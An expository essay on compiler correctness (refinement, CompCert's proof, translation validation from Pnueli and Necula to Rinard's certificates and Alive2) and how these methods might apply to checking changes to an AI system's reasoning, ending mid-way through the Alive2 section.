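# Verified compilers and translation validation as models for checking changes to an AI system's reasoning

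## What it means for a change to preserve meaning

A compiler translates software from a language people can read and write, such as C, into the simple instructions a processor can carry out, such as fetching a number, adding it to another, or jumping to a different instruction. The input is called the source program and the output is called the target program. During translation, a modern compiler rewrites the program many times to make it faster or smaller. Every rewrite has to preserve the program's meaning, but sometimes one doesn't. In the worst case, called a miscompilation, the compiler produces wrong code from a valid program without warning.

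Computer scientists have worked since the 1960s on ways to rule out miscompilation, or at least to catch it. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. When they move a system to new hardware, compress it, retrain it or rewrite its instructions, they want to know whether it still gets from question to answer as it should. Whether compiler methods can help them depends on what the methods require, and the first requirement is an exact account of what has to stay the same.

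### What has to stay the same

A compiler has to preserve only a program's observable behaviour, which is the part of its behaviour that counts for correctness. *Context and motivations*, an introduction to CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, lists what this includes: whether the program stops or runs forever, whether it stops normally or on an error, and every input and output along the way. Running time and memory use do not count. The C standard has an "as-if" rule to the same effect. Svoboda explains in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the C standards committee, that the compiled program must behave as if the written program were running, but need not operate that way. If a program sets one ordinary variable to 0 and then another to 1, the compiled code may set them in the opposite order or at the same time, because nobody outside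 the program can tell.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, first defines semantic preservation as source and target having exactly the same observable behaviours, then drops this definition as too strong to use, partly because a source program may permit several behaviours. Blazy (2023), in *Verified compilation*, gives an example in C. A variable `x` starts at 0, the function `f` adds 1 to `x` and returns the result, the function `g` subtracts 1 and returns the result, and the program computes `f() + g()`. If `f` runs first, the calls return 1 and 0, and the sum is 1. If `g` runs first, they return −1 and 0, and the sum is −1. C doesn't specify the order, so both answers are correct, and every compiler chooses one of them. The target then has fewer behaviours than the source, but the compilation is still correct. This one-way relation is called refinement, and it means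 that the new version may narrow the choices the old one left open but may not add any.

The other reason is undefined behaviour, the cases to which a language gives no meaning. In C, these include reading past the end of an array and adding signed integers whose sum is too large for the machine's number format. The C standard "imposes no requirements" on what happens then, so the compiler may do anything. Svoboda's draft gives the example of a programmer who tries to guard against overflow by increasing `x` only if `x + 1 > x`. The test can fail only if `x + 1` overflows, which is undefined for signed integers, so the standard allows a compiler to delete the test and keep the increase, and many compilers do.

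Leroy's working definition makes room for both kinds of freedom. Write S for the source, C for the compiled code and B for a behaviour:

`if S cannot go wrong, then for every B: if C can show B, S can show B`

"Going wrong" here means running into an undefined operation. Under this definition, if every behaviour of the source meets some requirement, such as never crashing, every behaviour of the compiled code meets it too. CompCert's manual describes the compiled behaviour as one that "improves on" a behaviour the source allows. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes refinement input by input for LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers. If the source function returns a well-defined value, the target must return the same value. If the source does something undefined outright, the target may do anything.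 LLVM also has a middle case, in which the source returns a "poison" value that stands for the result of, say, an overflow. The target may then return any value but may not introduce an outright undefined operation.

These definitions are needed to decide whether a difference between two outputs is a compiler error. *Isolating Compiler Bugs through Compilation Steps Analysis* (2025) describes an LLVM miscompilation in which one program printed 1 when compiled without optimisation and −1 with it. Blazy's program could produce the same two numbers under two correct compilers, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing which outputs the source program permits.

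### A compiler small enough to prove correct

McCarthy and Painter (1967) gave the first proof of a compiler's correctness in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*. Their source language had only constants, variables and addition. Their target machine had numbered registers and an accumulator, a special register for results, as Hutton and Bahr (2017) note in *Compiling a 50-Year Journey*. Later accounts, including Leroy's, often mistakenly describe it as a stack machine. Burstall introduced the stack version soon afterwards in *Proving properties of programs by structural induction*. It is easier to follow, and students now prove it as an exercise.

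A stack is a pile of numbers that a machine can reach only from the top. This machine has two kinds of instruction. `push` puts a number, or the current value of a variable, on top of the pile. `add` takes the top two numbers off and puts their sum back. The compiler has one rule for each form of expression:

- for a constant n, produce `push n`;
- for a variable x, produce `push x`;
- for a sum a + b, produce the code for a, then the code for b, then `add`.

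McCarthy and Painter's own sample expression was (x + 3) + (x + (y + 2)). The rules turn it into nine instructions. With x = 5 and y = 4 they run as follows, with the top of the stack on the right:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| push x | 5 |
| push 3 | 5, 3 |
| add | 8 |
| push x | 8, 5 |
| push y | 8, 5, 4 |
| push 2 | 8, 5, 4, 2 |
| add | 8, 5, 6 |
| add | 8, 11 |
| add | 19 |

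The answer is right, but this is one expression with one pair of values. The theorem covers all of them:

*For every expression e, all values of the variables and every stack s, running the compiled code of e on s leaves s as it was, with the value of e on top.*

The proof is by induction on the structure of the expression. One shows that the theorem holds for the simplest expressions, then that it holds for a larger expression whenever it holds for the parts.

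The code for a constant n is the single instruction `push n`. Running it on s puts n on top of s, and the value of the expression n is n, so the theorem holds. The same argument works for a variable.

For a sum a + b, suppose the theorem holds for a and for b, whose values are v and w. The machine first runs the code for a on the stack s, which leaves v on top of s. It then runs the code for b. Because the theorem holds for b on every stack, including s with v on top, this leaves w on top of v. Finally, `add` replaces v and w with v + w, the value of a + b, and leaves s unchanged. Every expression is built from constants and variables with finitely many sums, so the theorem holds for every expression.

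The statement has to cover "every stack", even though a user cares only about runs that start with an empty one. A proof of the narrower statement would get stuck at b, because b's code never starts with an empty stack inside a sum. *Module Compil*, a file from a course Leroy teaches, has the same argument in a form that a computer checks line by line, for a language that also has subtraction, conditions and loops.

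Two details of the 1967 version come up again with AI systems. McCarthy and Painter's machine used spare registers as scratch space, so a run changed more of the machine's state than just adding the answer. They proved the theorem using a partial equality, "the same except in these registers". Even in the smallest case, they had to specify which differences don't count. They also assumed that the plus sign in the source language and the machine's add instruction stand for the same operation, so the proof needs no property of addition, not even that the order or grouping of a sum makes no difference.

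### Proof, check and test

Burstall contrasted this kind of argument with traditional debugging, which tries a program on sample inputs. A proof covers every input at once. Leroy defines a verified compiler as one with a formal proof that, for every source program, it either reports an error or produces code that preserves the program's meaning. He points out that a compiler that always reports an error meets this definition but is useless. The proof rules out silently wrong code, and everything else is left to ordinary engineering. For a full-sized language such as C, which CompCert compiles, the proof is far too long to trust on paper, so it is written in a proof assistant, software that checks every step.

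Translation validation checks each of a compiler's translations separately instead of proving the compiler correct. A second program, the validator, tries to prove that the target program refines the source. A successful check covers only that translation. If the target does not refine the source, a good validator returns a counterexample, an input on which the target does something the source rules out. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether one preserves the meaning of the other, so a validator that never approves a wrong translation must reject some correct ones.

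Testing requires the least preparation. An engineer compiles a program, runs it on some inputs and compares the results with a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether a result is correct. The oracle is often another compiler, or the same one with fewer optimisations. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) reports a typical bug, in which a short program compiled by LLVM returned 143 instead of 0. If the oracle is right, one such failure proves that there is a bug. Passing many tests may make a bug less likely, but it doesn't prove that the next input will give the correct result.

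### Five kinds of change to an AI system's reasoning

A reasoning change is any change to the procedure by which an AI system gets from input to conclusion. In a language model, most of that procedure lies in the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Judging a change requires a reference, which is a statement or earlier version to compare the new version against. For a compiler, the reference is always the source program, together with the rules of its language. Whether an AI system has a reference depends on the kind of change. It is also unsettled which parts of an AI system's behavior count as observable. The as-if rule lets a compiler rearrange every internal step, but no standard settles whether a chain of thought is an internal step or part of the output.

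The change closest to compilation keeps the weights and runs them with different code or on different hardware. The old computation is the reference, and the new one is meant to match it, but rounding can make their results differ. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes to this effect the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently even when it is set to always take the most probable next word. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the software groups its additions, which changes the rounding. In one demonstration, the company multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that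 row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The inputs ran evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, so large terms nearly cancelled and rounding errors stood out. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how model outputs diverge across hardware, software and levels of precision.

So the reference in this first case is exact in principle but slightly imprecise in practice. If the old system gave several answers depending on how busy the server was, it resembles Blazy's C program with its two correct sums. The C standard specifies which orders of evaluation are allowed, but for a model on a server, the developer would have to list them.

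Compression changes a model's weights. The most common method is quantization, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. The uncompressed model is a good reference because it still exists and can run on the same inputs as the compressed one. The developer knows beforehand that the two models' outputs will not match exactly, so somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable and whether to measure it in the probabilities assigned to each next word, the final answers, or the share of correct answers on some set of questions.

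When a developer retrains a model, the old version is only a partial reference for the new one, because retraining is meant to change behaviour. Suppose the aim is to make the model refuse requests for malicious software. The old model's answers to arithmetic questions remain a standard for the new model, but its answers to requests for malware are the fault to correct. A student's question about how a famous computer virus worked falls in between, and the old model's answer does not settle what the new one should do. For that, the developer needs a separate statement of purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for defining a system's purpose and for assessing whether the system works as specified. A compiler writer can treat the first task as done, because the source program defines what the compiled program should do, but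 a developer who retrains a model cannot.

Developers can also leave a model's weights fixed and change the standing instructions in its prompt, the tools it can call, or settings such as how long it may reason before it answers. The reference then depends on the purpose of the change. If an engineer swaps a search tool for a faster one that should return the same pages, the old set-up is the reference, as with new hardware. If the engineer rewrites the instructions to change the system's behaviour, the case is closer to retraining. The new instructions then describe what the system should do, but in ordinary language, with no formal rules that fix which behaviours they permit.

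The last kind is a system that rewrites its own code or its own rules for reasoning. Each rewrite could be checked against the version just before it or against some original statement of what the system is for. In a compiler, this choice makes little difference to soundness because refinement is transitive. If each rewriting refines the one before, the last refines the first, and Leroy relies on this to prove a long compiler correct one stage at a time. Approximate agreement is not transitive, so if each of ten rewrites may change one answer in a hundred, the final version may differ from the first on as many as ten in a hundred.

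Even with exact refinement, a comparison with an intermediate version can also mislead by rejecting a correct translation. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) checks translations from C into Rust by compiling both programs to LLVM's internal language and comparing the compiled versions. A correct translation can fail this check because the C compiler may already have chosen a definite result for something the C source left undefined, and the Rust version need not produce the same result.

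## Proof for every program: CompCert

Leroy began work on CompCert around 2005, aiming to prove correct a compiler that makers of critical embedded software could use. The project released its first public version in March 2008. The compiler now compiles almost all of the 2011 version of C for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Its developers wrote most of it in the programming language of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, so that their proofs could refer directly to the compiler's code.

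### The theorem and its two conditions

In its 2009 form, the theorem covers deterministic programs, which do only one thing for given inputs. Write Comp for the compiler and, as before, S for the source, C for the compiled code and B for a behaviour. Leroy then proves, for every S, C and B:

`if Comp(S) = OK(C), and S shows B, and B is not "going wrong", then C shows B`

The condition `Comp(S) = OK(C)` means that compilation succeeded. The compiler may also report an error, because the source program is faulty or because it exceeds what the compiler can handle. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a function whose translation would run to 2³¹ instructions or more, too many for the processor's jumps to address. Because the proof assumes that compilation succeeded, it still holds if the compiler rejects difficult cases or stops when an internal check fails.

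The other condition is that the source program has no undefined behaviour, which the programmer has to ensure by other means. CompCert uses its own formal definition of C, which defines some behaviour that the standard leaves undefined. For example, a signed addition that overflows wraps round to a negative number, making the guard `x + 1 > x` fail. Many compilers delete this guard, but CompCert has to preserve its effect.

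Leroy considered a weaker theorem, which requires only that the compiled code meet the same specification as the source. If the specification is "print a prime number" and the source prints 7, the compiled program could print 11. This would permit more optimisations, but the proof would depend on each application's purpose and might have to be redone if that purpose changed, whereas a proof that the compiler preserves behaviour covers every specification.

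### Matching two runs step by step

The proof starts from a formal semantics for each language the compiler uses. The semantics defines what a state is (roughly, the current place in the program, the values of its variables and the contents of memory) and which states can follow each state. A step that calls an outside function, for instance to print something, also produces an event that records the function's name, arguments and result. The observable behaviour is the sequence of events and how the run ends, if it does.

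For each pass, or stage of translation, the developers define a simulation relation that matches states of the program before the pass (the source) with states of the program after it (the target). They then prove that the starting states match, that matching final states give the same result, and that whenever the source takes a step, the target can produce the same events and reach a state that matches the source's new state. By induction, the target reproduces the source's whole run.

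Choosing the relation is the hard part, and register allocation shows why. Before this pass, a program may use any number of temporary variables. A processor has only a few registers, so the pass has to let some temporaries share one. Suppose that `a` and `b` share register R1:

| Instruction | Temporaries afterwards | R1 afterwards | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a := 5 | a = 5 | 5 | a |
| b := a + 1 | a = 5, b = 6 | 6 | b |
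| print b | a = 5, b = 6 | 6 | none |

Leroy's relation requires a temporary to equal its register only while the temporary is "live", meaning that the program may still read its current value. After the second instruction only `b` is live, and the relation holds even though `a` is 5 and its register, R1, holds 6. A relation that required every temporary to equal its register would fail at that point.

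The proof that a step preserves this relation is then short. An addition reads two temporaries, so both are live beforehand, their registers hold the same values as the temporaries, and the two sums agree. The relation could break only if storing the sum overwrote another live temporary. The allocator's rule prevents this, because it forbids giving one register to two temporaries whose values the program needs at the same time. CompCert uses unproved code to search for a good assignment and checks the result with a small proved program.

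In register allocation, each source step corresponds to one target step. Other passes add or delete instructions, so a source step may correspond to several target steps or to none. Allowing none creates a loophole, because a target that has stalled can then match a source that loops for ever without producing any output. If the target stays in a single state that matches every state of the loop, each source step has its match.

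To close the loophole, Leroy assigns each source state a measure, in the simplest case a non-negative whole number, that must fall whenever the source takes a step and the target does not. Such a number cannot fall forever, so the target must eventually take a step. In the pass that generates assembly code, for example, one step in returning from a function has no corresponding instruction. Leroy gives return states the measure 1 and all others 0, which allows the source to take one step without the target, but not two in a row.

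### From one direction to the other, and from one pass to all

These forward simulations show that the compiled program can do what the source program does. A user needs the backward direction, which is that the source allows whatever the compiled program does. Leroy proves the forward direction because it is much easier, as the proof can follow the source program's execution. He then uses the compiled program's determinism to get the backward direction. If the compiled program has only one possible behaviour and can behave as the source does, it must behave as the source does.

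This step needs a proof that the assembly language is deterministic, on the assumption that the outside world is too. Without determinism, a forward proof would accept a compiled program that chose at random between the right answer and a wrong one. A language model that samples its words at random raises the same difficulty, because showing that a new version can still give the old answer does not show that it gives no others.

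In 2009 CompCert had 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages. Because refinement is transitive, the proofs for single passes combine into one theorem for the whole compiler, and an error in any pass is an error in the whole compiler. Each intermediate language needs its own semantics, but Leroy found that merging passes makes the proof larger than the separate proofs combined. The first published version allocated registers and moved surplus values to memory in a single pass, and splitting that pass in two simplified the proof overall. Blazy, one of the developers, told Kamburjan in *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation* (2024) that the many languages surprise compiler writers but make the proofs easier to maintain.

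The languages also carry guarantees from one pass to the next. A function call may overwrite certain registers, so the semantics of the language that register allocation produces sets those registers to "undefined" at every call. The proof for register allocation has to show that the program never relies on their values after a call, which allows later passes to put any value there.

### Effort and speed

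Leroy's overview of the whole compiler gives its size as 42,000 lines of Rocq, which took about three person-years of work. The compiler itself made up 14% of the lines, the semantics of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, a standard free compiler. It was 7% slower on average than GCC's code at the first level of optimisation and 12% slower at the second. These speed comparisons are historical. They were made on a PowerPC processor against GCC 4.0.1, using a small set of programs that Leroy put together because CompCert did not yet accept the standard benchmarks.

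Each new optimisation has to be useful enough to justify the work of proving it correct. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, give the example of inlining, which replaces a call to a function with the function's own code. The pass has about 560 lines of code and about 2,100 lines of proof, because merging two functions also rearranges their memory. Long proofs also create more work when Rocq changes or when the developers add support for a processor or alter CompCert's internals. Partly for this reason, CompCert optimises only moderately, which puts off users with less critical software. Even the developers who adapted seL4, an operating-system kernel with its own correctness proof, to CompCert found the resulting code too slow.

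Coding agents may be changing how much work this takes. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents working in parallel moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant, in six weeks. That is far less calendar time than three person-years, but the agents started from a finished design and proofs, so it is weak evidence about the work needed to verify a new compiler. They also had to translate the semantics and the theorem statements, and a mistake in either can leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

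### What the proof rests on

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines CompCert's trusted base in detail and compares the theoretical risks with the bugs found in practice.

CompCert's proof relies first on Rocq's kernel, which checks finished proofs. Errors in the tools that help people construct proofs do no harm, because the kernel rechecks what those tools produce. Developers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that anyone would trigger such a bug by accident, overlook it, and so accept a wrong optimisation that testing also missed.

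A tool called the extractor translates the compiler from Rocq into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler turns the result into the program that people use. The extractor and the OCaml compiler both belong to the trusted base. CompCert may be the only major project that relies on the extractor, so the tool has had little testing elsewhere. However, Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that made CompCert miscompile.

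The axioms are statements that Rocq accepts without proof. Three of them are general principles, such as "every statement is either true or false", and logicians have shown that they introduce no contradiction. Others declare that a certain OCaml function exists. These can allow Rocq to prove something false about the running program, because a function in Rocq always returns the same result for the same input, while an OCaml function may not. Monniaux and Boulmé show a program that calls an OCaml counter twice and compares the results. Rocq can prove the results equal, but they differ when the program runs. Monniaux and Boulmé found no CompCert bug of this kind.

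The semantics of C is a more practical concern. The theorem is about CompCert's formal definition of C, and nobody can prove that this definition agrees with the official standard, because the standard is written in English. *Formal Verification of the Safegcd Implementation* (2025), which relies on the definition to verify a cryptographic routine, notes that the definition has contained small errors. Blazy told Kamburjan that, to look for such errors, the developers wrote semantics in several styles and proved these equivalent. They also turned the semantics into an interpreter that they could test on ordinary and randomly generated programs.

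Unproved code also prepares the source text before the proved passes begin. In one program, this code made an array one byte too short. The array should have taken its size from a local array `t` of four bytes, but CompCert used a global array `t` of three bytes. AbsInt's *CompCert v3.17*, the notes for the February 2026 release, lists another correction to this code, in its handling of `switch` statements.

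Most of the bugs lay at the opposite end. The proof stops at a data structure that describes assembly instructions. Unproved OCaml code then expands some of these into longer sequences and prints everything as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into a runnable program. Two faults in this last stretch produced wrong code without any warning:

- **Printing.** Some "fused multiply-add" instructions, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, came out with their arguments in the wrong order. The text was still a valid instruction, so the assembler accepted it. CompCert uses these instructions only when a programmer explicitly asks for them, which is why the bug lasted.
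- **Copying memory.** CompCert has a built-in operation that copies a block of memory. The code that expanded it tested incorrectly whether two of the registers involved were the same. On four families of processor, the wrong code then assembled and linked normally.

An error in the model of the processor is harder to notice, because the proofs still succeed. Monniaux and Boulmé describe one in a version of CompCert for the KVX processor. In the model, a special load instruction returned 0 for any address outside the program's data. The real processor returns 0 only for addresses it cannot access, and otherwise returns whatever is stored at the address. The developers corrected the model so that the result is undefined, and later passes may no longer rely on it being 0.

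None of the bugs Monniaux and Boulmé found were in the proved parts, and earlier tests with random programs generated by Csmith led to the same conclusion. This is strong evidence that the proof prevents bugs in the parts it covers. Monniaux and Boulmé argue that academic work focuses too much on axioms and extraction. They recommend checking the assembly model against real platforms and testing the printing code systematically.

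### Use in aircraft and nuclear plants

Avionics developers have often turned off almost all compiler optimisations to make approval easier, so even moderate optimisation is a gain for them. According to Blazy, avionics and nuclear users chose CompCert mainly to get faster code while keeping the traceability that certification authorities require.

In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use in a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72, two regional aircraft. This was the first time that using a compiler earned credit under DO-178C, the main standard for approving airborne software. *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), by AbsInt, which sells CompCert, explains that such credit lets an applicant eliminate, reduce or automate some of the checks the standard requires. CompCert's credit supports the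 check that properties of the source code still hold in the compiled code.

TELEPERM XS is a platform made by the nuclear company Framatome for systems that control reactors or shut them down safely. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026), written by two Framatome engineers, describes how the platform turns an engineer's diagram into a running program. The diagram consists of standard blocks, such as an adder or a switch, joined by signal lines. A generator translates it into C. A separate program, which shares no code with the generator, then checks that the C code has exactly the blocks and connections of the diagram, and that each block runs before any block that needs its output in the same cycle. The diagram leaves the order of unconnected blocks open, so the check accepts any order for them. CompCert compiles the C code only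 if this check succeeds, and Framatome uses none of CompCert's unproved extensions.

The generated C code copies thousands of small signals from one place to another, and CompCert handled these copies badly. It kept each copy as a single built-in operation through all its optimisations and expanded it only at the end, in the same unproved code where the register bug had been. Optimising the copies there would have enlarged the trusted base, so Berard and Kreckel changed Chamois-CompCert, a research version of the compiler, to merge neighbouring copies, use wider instructions and do most of the expansion in a proved pass. The rest of the expansion, a simple one-to-one translation of the smallest copies, remains unproved.

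On 82 processors running an actual safety system's specification, the functions that route input signals became 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.90 times as fast after the engineers also changed the generator to sort its variables. These gains apply to those functions, not to whole programs. Framatome has not yet brought the new compiler into its product. Berard and Kreckel expect proof to help when somebody later makes a local change to a diagram, but they don't expect it to replace testing of the complete system.

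### What the theorem leaves out

CompCert's theorem does not count running time or memory use as observable behaviour, so a program can satisfy the theorem and still fail in use. CompCert's model assumes unlimited memory. When the compiler runs out of registers, it moves values to the stack, the memory that holds the working data of active functions, so a program that fitted in the available space before compilation may overflow it afterwards. Leroy suggests establishing the memory limit directly on the compiled code instead of hoping that compilation preserves it.

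The theorem also doesn't cover information leaks. Programmers write cryptographic code so that its timing does not depend on the secret key, because an attacker could learn about the key by measuring how long the program takes. A compiler can break this property without changing the program's output. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) lists separate work proving that the property is preserved in CompCert. Blazy told Kamburjan that such proofs are harder because they have to compare different executions of a program. Her team had to extend the existing simulation proof before they could reuse much of it.

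The theorem also does not cover programs whose threads share memory. Evaluating an expression is one step in the source semantics, but it takes several instructions in the compiled code. Another thread can run between those instructions, which may produce behaviour that is impossible under the source semantics. Blazy still described this as an open problem in 2024.

### What the method needs from its object

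CompCert's proof depends on a written semantics for both the source and target languages. In 2009 the definition of the source language took 1,100 lines and each intermediate language took 300 to 600, short enough for an expert to review. If a developer moves a neural network to new hardware, someone could in principle write such definitions for the old and new computations, since both are arithmetic on known numbers. Retraining is different because the old model is only a partial reference for the new one.

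The method also works only if the change can be divided into separate passes, each with a reason why it is harmless. The developers could prove register allocation correct because they could state exactly which values the program still needed at each point. Training also proceeds in many small steps, but there is no comparable account of what each step leaves unchanged.

Finally, the design has to stay in use long enough to justify the work of proving it correct. Leroy moved CompCert's back-end, the part that generates assembly code, to ARM in about three weeks and changed less than 15% of the development, because most of it did not depend on the processor. C also changes slowly, and users have been able to rely on the same basic theorem since 2008. A company that replaces its AI model every few months would benefit more from a proof about the software that runs all its models than from a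 proof about any one model.

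## Checking each translation separately

Anyone who changes a verified compiler also has to repair its proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued that this burden discourages improvements and tends to freeze a compiler's design. They proposed translation validation instead, which compares the source program with the target program regardless of how the compiler produced it, so changing the compiler doesn't require redoing a proof.

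Pnueli and his co-authors split their validator into two parts. An analyser produces either a detailed proof or a counterexample, and a much simpler program then checks the proof. They wanted this second program to be so simple that a person could almost confirm its correctness by reading it.

People can spend years on a proof about a compiler, but the check on each translation runs after every compilation, so it has to be automatic. No algorithm can find a proof of correct translation for every pair of programs, so Pnueli and colleagues relied on knowing how one particular compiler generates code. That compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continually to inputs, into C. Every C program it produced was a single loop that worked out which inputs were due, read them, calculated the outputs, wrote them and saved some values for the next round. At one point near the end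 of the loop, the C variables held the same values as the variables in the SIGNAL program, so the validator could compare the two programs there.

They demonstrated this on a program that reads a number, counts down from it to 1 and then reads another number. The example was enough to explain the method, but ordinary optimising compilers rearrange programs far more freely.

### Necula's validator for GCC

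*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the method to GCC without modifying the compiler. GCC ran up to 13 passes and could write out its intermediate version of a program after each one. Necula's validator compares each version with the one before it, function by function. It counts two versions as equivalent if they make the same function calls and return the same results, with the same memory contents at each call and return.

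The validator begins with symbolic execution, which means running code on names instead of numbers. These two fragments follow one of Necula's examples, with new names and fewer steps:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| a := 5 | p := i * 5 |
| b := a + i | q := 5 + i |
| c := i * a | return q + p |
| d := a + i | |
| return d + c | |

They look different, but symbolic execution reduces both to `return (5 + i) + (i * 5)`. It removes differences in temporary variable names, the order of independent instructions and repeated calculations.

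Next, the validator walks through both versions in parallel and collects equations that must hold if they are equivalent. Where both return, the returned values and the contents of memory must be equal. Where the source branches, the validator guesses whether the compiler kept, reversed or deleted the branch, using clues such as the order of function calls and the serial numbers that GCC gives to instructions. If it guesses that the branch was kept, it adds an equation between the two conditions. If it guesses that the branch was deleted, it adds an equation stating that the condition always has the same value. A wrong guess normally produces equations that the validator cannot solve, so it causes a false alarm rather than a missed bug.

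Finally, the validator solves the equations, starting with the simplest. If the source returns `i` and the target returns the register `r0`, `i = r0` must hold at that point. The solver carries this requirement back towards the start of the function and collects what must hold at each pair of matching points. The result is a simulation relation like the ones CompCert's developers had to devise themselves.

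One of Necula's examples is a loop that stores `g * i + 3` in position `i` of an array, for `i` from 0 upwards. The compiler replaces the multiplication with a running total `r`, which starts at 3 and grows by a saved copy of `g` in each round. The validator needs the relation `r = g * i + 3`. When the loop starts, `i` is 0 and `r` is 3, so the relation holds. Each round adds 1 to `i` and `g` to `r`, and the relation still holds because `g * (i + 1) + 3` equals `(g * i + 3) + g`. If a faulty compiler had started `r` at 0, the equation for the start of the loop would reduce to 3 = 0, and the validator would raise an alarm.

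The argument also depends on `g` staying the same while the loop writes to the array. A write past the end of the array could change `g`, but such a write is undefined behavior in C. GCC assumes it doesn't happen, and the validator has to assume the same or it would reject a correct translation.

Necula ran the validator while compiling two large programs, GCC itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). The results for GCC were:

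| Pass | Branches it failed to match | Equations left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Branch optimisation | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Removal of repeated calculations | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Loop optimisation | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Register allocation | 0% | 0.1% |
| Instruction scheduling | 0% | 0.01% |

Necula counts these failures as false alarms. Each function produces many equations, so for some optimisations about one function in ten raised a false alarm. At that rate, a person would have to investigate nearly 600 functions after a single pass over GCC. Checking a pass also took about four times as long as the pass itself.

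To test whether the validator could find real errors, Necula ran it on an older version of GCC with known bugs in register allocation and loop unrolling, and it caught both. For the loop unrolling bug, it raised three false alarms along with the real one, in a program of only 100 lines. Necula concluded that the validator needed to raise fewer false alarms before anyone could use it in practice. It was still small for what it covered, with 10,500 lines of code, about as many as a typical GCC pass.

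### Proving the validator instead of the compiler

A validator can have bugs of its own, and a bug could make it accept a wrong translation. Leroy therefore defines a verified validator as one with a formal proof of this statement, for every source program S and compiled program C:

`if Validate(S, C) = true, then C preserves S`

An ordinary, unproved compiler combined with this validator meets the definition of a verified compiler. The combination compiles S, runs the validator on the result, and returns C if the validator accepts it or reports an error otherwise. Every program it returns has passed the validator and so, by the formula, preserves its source. This guarantee doesn't depend on any proof about the code that does the translating, so it would still hold if developers rewrote that code.

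The formula guarantees nothing when the validator returns false. The translation may be wrong, or it may be correct in a way the validator cannot verify.

Leroy recommends this approach when the validator is smaller and simpler than the code it checks. Register allocation, which CompCert handles this way, is a good example. The Hasp Project's course slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, explain that checking a proposed allocation is much easier than proving a precise specification of the allocator. Leroy also describes verified validators for two further CompCert optimisations, one that reorders instructions to suit the processor and one that moves calculations to places where they run less often.

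### Certificates

Necula's validator has to infer what the compiler did, even though that information was available when the compiler made the change. In *Credible Compilation*, Rinard (1999) proposed that the compiler supply a certificate, in this case a complete proof that the new program does what the old one did. A simple checker then only has to confirm the proof.

In Rinard's example, a program sets `x` to 1 and `y` to 2, then enters a loop containing `i := i + x + y`. The compiler replaces this instruction with `i := i + 3`. The certificate first states that `x = 1` and `y = 2` whenever the program reaches the instruction. The program can reach it from the assignments before the loop, which set these values, or from the previous iteration, which changes neither variable, and the checker confirms the claim in both cases. The certificate then matches points in the old program with points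 in the new one and states that `i` has the same value at both. Since `x + y` is 3, the old and new instructions add the same amount to `i`, so its values stay equal. If the loop also changed `y`, the claim that `y = 2` would be false on the second iteration, and the checker would reject the certificate.

When a check fails, the compiler discards the pass's result and continues with the earlier program. The program misses an optimisation, but the faulty pass does no harm. Rinard expected this to change how people build compilers. A developer could add a pass written hastily or by a stranger. A pass could even make a change without first analysing whether it is allowed, and rely on the checker to filter out the mistakes.

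Rinard's report proves that the rules for checking certificates are sound, but he had not yet built a compiler that produces certificates. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) later made parts of LLVM's optimiser produce proofs, checked them with a program verified in Rocq, and found four new miscompilation bugs. A certificate can also be less than a full proof. Namjoshi, Tagliabue and Zuck (2013) describe a compiler in which each optimisation outputs only the relation between the old and new programs, and an automatic theorem prover completes the proof.

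In a related method called proof-carrying code, the certificate proves something about the compiled program without comparing it to any source, for example that the program never makes an illegal memory access. Such a certificate would suit a retrained AI model better than a comparison with the old model, because the old model only partly shows how the new one should behave. But the certificate would cover only requirements somebody had managed to state exactly.

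### Alive2 and the search for a counterexample

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of code and hundreds of contributors. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator that compares LLVM functions before and after optimisation. The validator translates both versions into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetical conditions). Z3 searches for an input on which the optimised function behaves in a way the original does not allow. If none exists, the optimisation is correct, subject to the validator's limits.

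Alive2 splits this question into smaller ones. Among other things, it checks whether any input causes undefined behavior in the target but not the source, whether any input makes only the target return poison (LLVM's marker for an invalid result), and whether the two can return different ordinary values for the same input.

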